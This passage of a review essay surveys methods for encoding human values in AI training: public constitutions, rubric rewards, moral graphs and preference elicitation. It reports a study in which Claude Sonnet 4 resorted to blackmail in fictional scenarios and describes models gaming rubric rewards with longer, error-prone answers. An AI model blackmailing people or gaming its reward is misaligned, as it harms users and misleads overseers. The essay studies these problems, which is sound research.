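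The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for a judge. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas.

The models were almost equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landing was real, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, while the other model refused to answer. But Huang and colleagues did not measure how well either model followed its principles, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated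 whether models trained this way follow a given principle.

### Principles drawn from people's reasons

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built a constitution from the reasons raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer2 and from PRISM survey answers about how AI should behave. A language model rewrote each comment as one or more general principles. The researchers grouped similar principles, had the model summarise each group, and kept five principles from each source.

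One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask the user to explain, and the rater preferred the longer one. A model trained only on the label might learn to prefer detail. The rater commented that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive, especially in asking the user to rephrase "in English".

The two sources also differed in emphasis. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM answers but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 comments. For words related to safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. Bell and colleagues explain that raters rarely comment on principles a model already follows.

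About 80% of 51 people preferred this constitution to one that a language model had inferred from labels alone. Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time and showed no significant preference, so the first group's preference seems to depend on what each list covers as a whole.

The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution, using DPO on pairs that an AI had judged. The models scored almost the same on standard tests. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the other model. The new constitution added the raters' reasons and the PRISM answers together, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed, and the gap in safety may come mostly from PRISM.

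Principles therefore restore the reasons that preference labels leave out, at least in a document that people can inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values much easier for the public to debate than when they are implicit in thousands of raters' choices. The approach also needs relatively little human data. But condensing many statements into a short list usually removes how strongly people held their views, how much they doubted them, and the exceptions that few of them mentioned.

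### Reasons as training text

A developer can avoid reducing principles to choices by training the model on text that explains those principles. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to generate training text and to rank answers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the explanations matter. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

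In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude wrote careful answers based on the constitution. Although none of the examples put an AI in a dilemma, this dataset worked as well as a dataset of AI dilemmas 28 times its size. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 times as high.

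Training on good behaviour therefore differs from training on good reasons, even when the visible choice is the same. Text can also include the rater's exception and doubt about the sister without turning them into numbers. However, Claude wrote the explanations in this experiment, and the company wrote the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether the model misbehaved, so the results don't show that reasons from interviews would bring a chatbot's advice closer to what the interviewees want.

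### A rubric for the sister

Each criterion in a rubric usually has a weight. A judge model assesses an answer on each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted sum of those verdicts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes developers using rubrics for open-ended requests and, in areas such as mathematics, alongside automatic checks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula. If $g_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, the reward is

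$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The rubric below is based on the invented interview, and its weights are also invented. A negative weight marks something to avoid, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. The columns show the points each answer earns when the prompt mentions that the sister has epilepsy and lives alone.

| Criterion | Weight | A: drive over | B: ask what happened |
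|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened before advising | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Treats contact as the sister's decision | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tells the user to go at once if the prompt suggests danger | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks several questions | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 13 | | 7 | 8 |

B wins by 0.62 to 0.54, although the rater would want A here and danger has the largest weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The original prompt doesn't suggest danger, so both answers satisfy the third criterion. B then wins by 1.00 to 0.54, as the rater would want.

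The developer could raise the weight on danger to more than 6 so that A wins, but adding another minor criterion that B meets would raise the threshold again. A veto is more robust. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed violation of certain criteria cancels the credit for everything else. If failing to respond to danger triggered a veto, B would score zero. The veto would also make respect for the sister irrelevant in an emergency rather than outweighed, and the rater may not have said which it should be.

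The total doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Suppose a third answer tells the user to go at once and to leave if the sister is fine and wants to be alone, but also asks five questions. It earns 3 points for respect and 5 for danger, for a total of 8 out of 13, the same as B's. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that different sets of verdicts can receive the same reward. They replace the fixed sum with a statistical estimate of quality that depends on how well each criterion distinguishes between the model's current answers. In tests with a small model, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over standard training.

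### Where the weights come from

Someone had to translate the rater's words from the interview into the weights 3, 5 and −2. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria from a question and a reference answer, labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and assigns it a weight.

For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues had about 1,000 participants from 19 countries rank four answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. The participants then rated six criteria from −10 to +10 and could write and rate others. The full dataset has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria the answer meets.

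Under this rule, a criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 contributes 10 points. A criterion that 16 people rated +5 on average also contributes 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half give it −10, it contributes 0, the same as if nobody cared about it.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, weighted equally. This removes conflicting views and most of the information about strength. Yet when 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, both versions predicted their choices about equally well. People preferred the higher-scored answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the group's combined ranking.

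Other evidence on weights is mixed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows how equal weights let several points of style outweigh a factual error. But in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), weighting criteria by their stated importance was less accurate than weighting them equally in four of ten settings, and equally accurate in two. The paper's explanation is that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the difference between the answers on that criterion. If every answer respects the sister, a large weight on respect changes nothing. Weights learned from labelled data improved accuracy in nine of the ten settings, but they require those labels and can overfit. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from weighting and concluded that the choice of criteria matters more.

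### What models learn from rubrics

Rubrics keep reasons and conditions separate until the scores are added up, and the weights give some information about how much the rater cares about each one. Doubt is harder to include. A developer could turn "not very sure" into a smaller weight, but then an uncertain rater would look the same as one who cares less. The developer could instead add a criterion that the answer should include a question about how often the sister goes quiet.

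Judging can be cheap once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on prompts with about seven expert-checked criteria each, and the judge cost about $12 in total. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best point in training. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some of those for content and facts. The test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so a higher score doesn't establish that people would prefer the answers.

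Models can also learn to satisfy the list while giving readers worse answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) explains that rubrics tend to list many things an answer should contain and few it should avoid, because nobody can list every possible mistake. Each extra sentence might earn another point, so answers grow longer and contain more errors. In the sister example, a model could learn to mention respect, danger, illness and uncertainty in every reply, regardless of which matters to this user, and its developer would still see the score rise.

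### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to preserve the situations in which people's values apply. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out considerations that are only a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the check for quiet expresses something the person values.

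GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three difficult questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. If a participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or when the participant had acted on it. GPT-4 then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct.

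The researchers next had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. By "wiser", the researchers mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else important. When a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers linked the two values for that context, and these links form the moral graph.

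In the sister's case, one card might be about noticing whether she has chosen to keep her distance, and another about noticing whether the silence is unlike her. People might judge the first wiser when the relative has just argued with the user, and the second wiser when the relative may be in danger. The graph can store both judgments without contradiction because each has its own context.

To find the leading value in a context, the researchers use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. PageRank passes support along the links between values, so if people judge value D wiser than A, and A wiser than B, D also benefits from the votes for A over B. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with relevant experience expressed most often, moved towards the top of this ranking as the researchers added more votes, but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

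The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 links. After seeing where their own value ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. The researchers acknowledge that the stories may have influenced these judgments, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom.

The moral graph preserves reasons and exceptions better than a short constitution does. It records little about the strength of support for a link, because a narrow majority can create the same kind of link as unanimous agreement. Participants can express doubt about a comparison, but the finished link doesn't show how many did.

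More information could be lost in training. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the leading value for each point in a conversation and having people or a model rate answers against it. They also suggest ranking answers by where their values sit in the graph and training on the resulting pairs, which would be a return to pairwise preference labels. They had not trained a model on the graph when they published the paper.

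Their organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, later released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model trained on example conversations and then with DPO. It marks the parts of its answers that follow from a particular consideration, so users can see the stated reason. A language model, rather than interviewed people, identified the considerations for the training conversations. The developers published no accompanying paper, and the model's description gives no test results.

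### Asking the user before acting

An assistant can also interview its own user and keep the answers in the conversation, with no new training. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people, who each spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling examples or writing a description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to predict their decisions on new cases. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual decision, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

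For recommending articles, open questions worked significantly better than labelling examples, whether the examples were random or chosen for variety. A person can say in one sentence that they avoid politics, which is harder to infer from a set of labelled articles. In a second task, GPT-4 predicted when people would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Its questions led to better predictions than knowing nothing about the person, but the study was too small to show an advantage over written descriptions, and nobody labelled examples for that task.

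In the third task, on rules for valid email addresses, one participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but then accepted one ending in ".edu", which shows why a stated rule needs testing. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and the researchers saw no sign that the questions had changed people's later decisions.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) complicates the case for open questions. When a language model made the predictions, open questions again did far better than pairwise ones. But the best results came from pairwise questions combined with an explicit statistical model of the person's preferences. That model tracked the remaining uncertainty about those preferences and used it to choose the next comparison. It couldn't use free-form answers, so the experiment doesn't show how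 well open questions would work with such a model.

An assistant can recover all four kinds of missing information from a single user by asking why they prefer a response, how strongly, when they wouldn't prefer it, and how sure they are. The main drawback is that this takes up the user's time, and the sister still has no say. These experiments measured predictions and did not test how models trained to ask questions behave.

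### Testing principles with labels

People may endorse a principle without knowing what it implies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that agreement with phrases such as "respect autonomy" may be a non-attitude, meaning a response with no real opinion behind it. It also suggests that people might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Having people choose between actual answers shows whether they accept what the principle produces.

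For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four answers to each prompt. A language model ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements were in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model then looked for changes to the rules that would explain the disagreements, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

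A researcher who read people's written explanations could infer that they wanted the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The agreement figure may somewhat overstate how much the rules themselves contributed, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

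A disagreement between the judge and the raters doesn't show whether the rule is wrong, the judge misapplied it or the raters overlooked something. In the sister case, though, a few labels on the right prompt could reveal a missing exception. If a principle says only to respect her wishes, the judge will choose B even when she has epilepsy and lives alone. If raters choose A there, an interviewer could ask them what the exception should be.

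Labels can also supply the scale that interviews lack. In the rubric above, A earns $w + 2$ points on the epilepsy prompt, where $w$ is the weight on danger, and B earns 8. If raters prefer A, $w$ must be greater than 6. Suppose the user instead mentions only that the sister had a cold last week, the judge counts this as a sign of danger, and raters prefer B. No single value of $w$ fits both choices, so the developer would need to define danger more precisely before adjusting the weight.
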